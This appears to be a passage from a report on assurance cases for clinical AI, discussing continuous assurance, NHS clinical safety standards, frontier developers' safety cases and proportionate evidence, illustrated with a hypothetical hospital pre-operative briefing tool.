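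Continuous assurance is meant to keep an assurance case up to date automatically. In *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, presented at the AAAI conference, Zhao (2026) stores each piece of evidence in a form a computer can check. Each record contains the property, a description, the measure, its value, the test conditions and a digital fingerprint of the exact version tested. Rules combine the records, and an automated gate blocks any release that breaks the safety policy. In one illustration, a system must score above 0.95 for resisting attacks.

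This would help with the monitoring row, since a new model version would no longer match the old fingerprint. But a hospital that uses a model through a supplier's online service may have no file to fingerprint. Enforcing a threshold at the gate also doesn't establish that the threshold is the right one. If the policy is "concordance above 90", the software will apply it correctly and still release the brief that omits bleomycin.

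An assurance case also needs careful rules for combining evidence. Zhao suggests giving a pair of voting models the lower of their two robustness scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. That rule would be too generous for two steps that must both work, because if they fail on different inputs, both may work on only 40% of inputs. Zhao is more cautious about evidence whose meaning changes from one stage to the next. Even if a data set contains no personal information, a model trained on it still needs its own test for memorised data. By the same reasoning, a model's benchmark score should not be applied unchanged to a clinical tool built with it.

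English clinical safety standards are less detailed about AI but have more practical force. According to NHS England, DCB0129 requires manufacturers to manage clinical risk in proportion to the danger, maintain safety documentation and appoint a clinical safety officer. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* requires a risk assessment from the manufacturer and, under DCB0160, from the organisation that adopts the product. It describes the guidance as "legally required", although the statutory duty is so far only to "have regard to" the standards. According to the AI and Digital Regulations Service, manufacturers that follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, must still follow DCB0129 where it applies.

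Both standards are under review. The consultation closed on 11 September 2026 and followed 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, according to the SCSC. HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* reports that one reason is developers' move away from the "waterfall" method, in which they complete one stage before starting the next. A safety file written once at the end suits that method much better than it suits a model that changes every few months.

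Medical device rules are moving in the same direction. In September, MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) published recommendations for a new framework. The government has accepted all 44 and is introducing monitoring throughout the life of AI medical devices, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. The York tool therefore needs a plan for the last row of the table before release.

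### Comparisons in AI developers' safety cases

Developers of the most capable models now write safety cases too. Habli and colleagues report that Anthropic has published preliminary ones and uses safety cases to support its policy on when a model needs stronger safeguards. They caution that such arguments are at an early stage and have not had independent scrutiny.

Some of the thresholds are comparative. One capability level suggested by Google DeepMind concerns whether a model significantly helps a non-expert develop a known biological threat "compared to other means", that is, compared with what the person could do without the model. This is a sensible way to measure how much danger a model adds, but someone still has to decide how much added danger is acceptable.

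Developers also compare each model with its predecessor, as OpenAI did with its replayed conversations. Such a comparison supports a release only if the predecessor was acceptable.

OpenAI's November 2026 account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, reports that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and on to release. It also describes controls, including a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The 35-second limit describes a safeguard without comparing one model with another, which a ranking can't do. It would not help a hospital estimate how often a pre-operative brief omits a risk, so the hospital would still need a safety case for that task.

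### Lighter evidence where less is at stake

Full assurance takes a lot of work. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite a safety-critical system on the Paris RER railway, where engineers spent 100 person-years on safety assurance for about 20,000 lines of code. If hospitals required similar effort for every use of a language model, they would reject many harmless tools, or staff would use them without telling anyone.

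Most frameworks therefore adjust the evidence to the risk. Habli and colleagues expect more detail when a system is more critical, novel or uncertain. Li and colleagues propose three tiers of clinical risk for automated graders. Aircraft software has five assurance levels. Bloomfield and Rushby would accept less evidence for a less dangerous item, but still require its argument to be logically sound. HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026) reports that this NHS assessment has had fewer questions for suppliers since April, and no longer requires their clinical safety officers to take NHS Digital's training.

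A good comparative score, a short list of hazards and a way to report mistakes might be enough for a tool that rewrites directions to the car park in plainer language. The York tool needs stronger evidence because an omission can lead to a death. An intermediate case would be a version that only suggests which records an anaesthetist should read first, while the anaesthetist still reads them all. The hospital could accept weaker evidence for that version, provided that the order doesn't delay care for an urgent patient.

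The stakes can rise even if the software doesn't change. A clinic may introduce the tool as a second reader of records and later, when staff are short, stop having a nurse read them. A light assurance case should therefore state which changes in use would invalidate it and name someone responsible for noticing them.

### The danger of paperwork

A hospital could fill in every cell of the table and be no safer, a danger the Nimrod review highlighted. Habli and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from how people think about risk while making the case, and that the document alone offers little.

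Automation could make the problem worse, because a continuously updated case with a green mark beside each claim looks more convincing than an old file, even if both rest on the same poor list of hazards. Outside review would not fully solve the problem either. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe research which found that, for more than a century, physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of physical constants, such as the speed of light, despite repeated experiments and peer review.

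A hospital can at least look for signs that the assurance case affects decisions. It can check whether a result has ever delayed a release or changed the design, whether staff know which finding would make them withdraw the tool, and whether anyone has the authority to withdraw it. For the York tool, the hospital could ask a clinician outside the project to spend a few days trying to defeat each row of the table, starting with the record of a patient who once had bleomycin. If the brief omits the drug and the dashboard still shows green, the tool should not go into use, however complete the rest of the file is.
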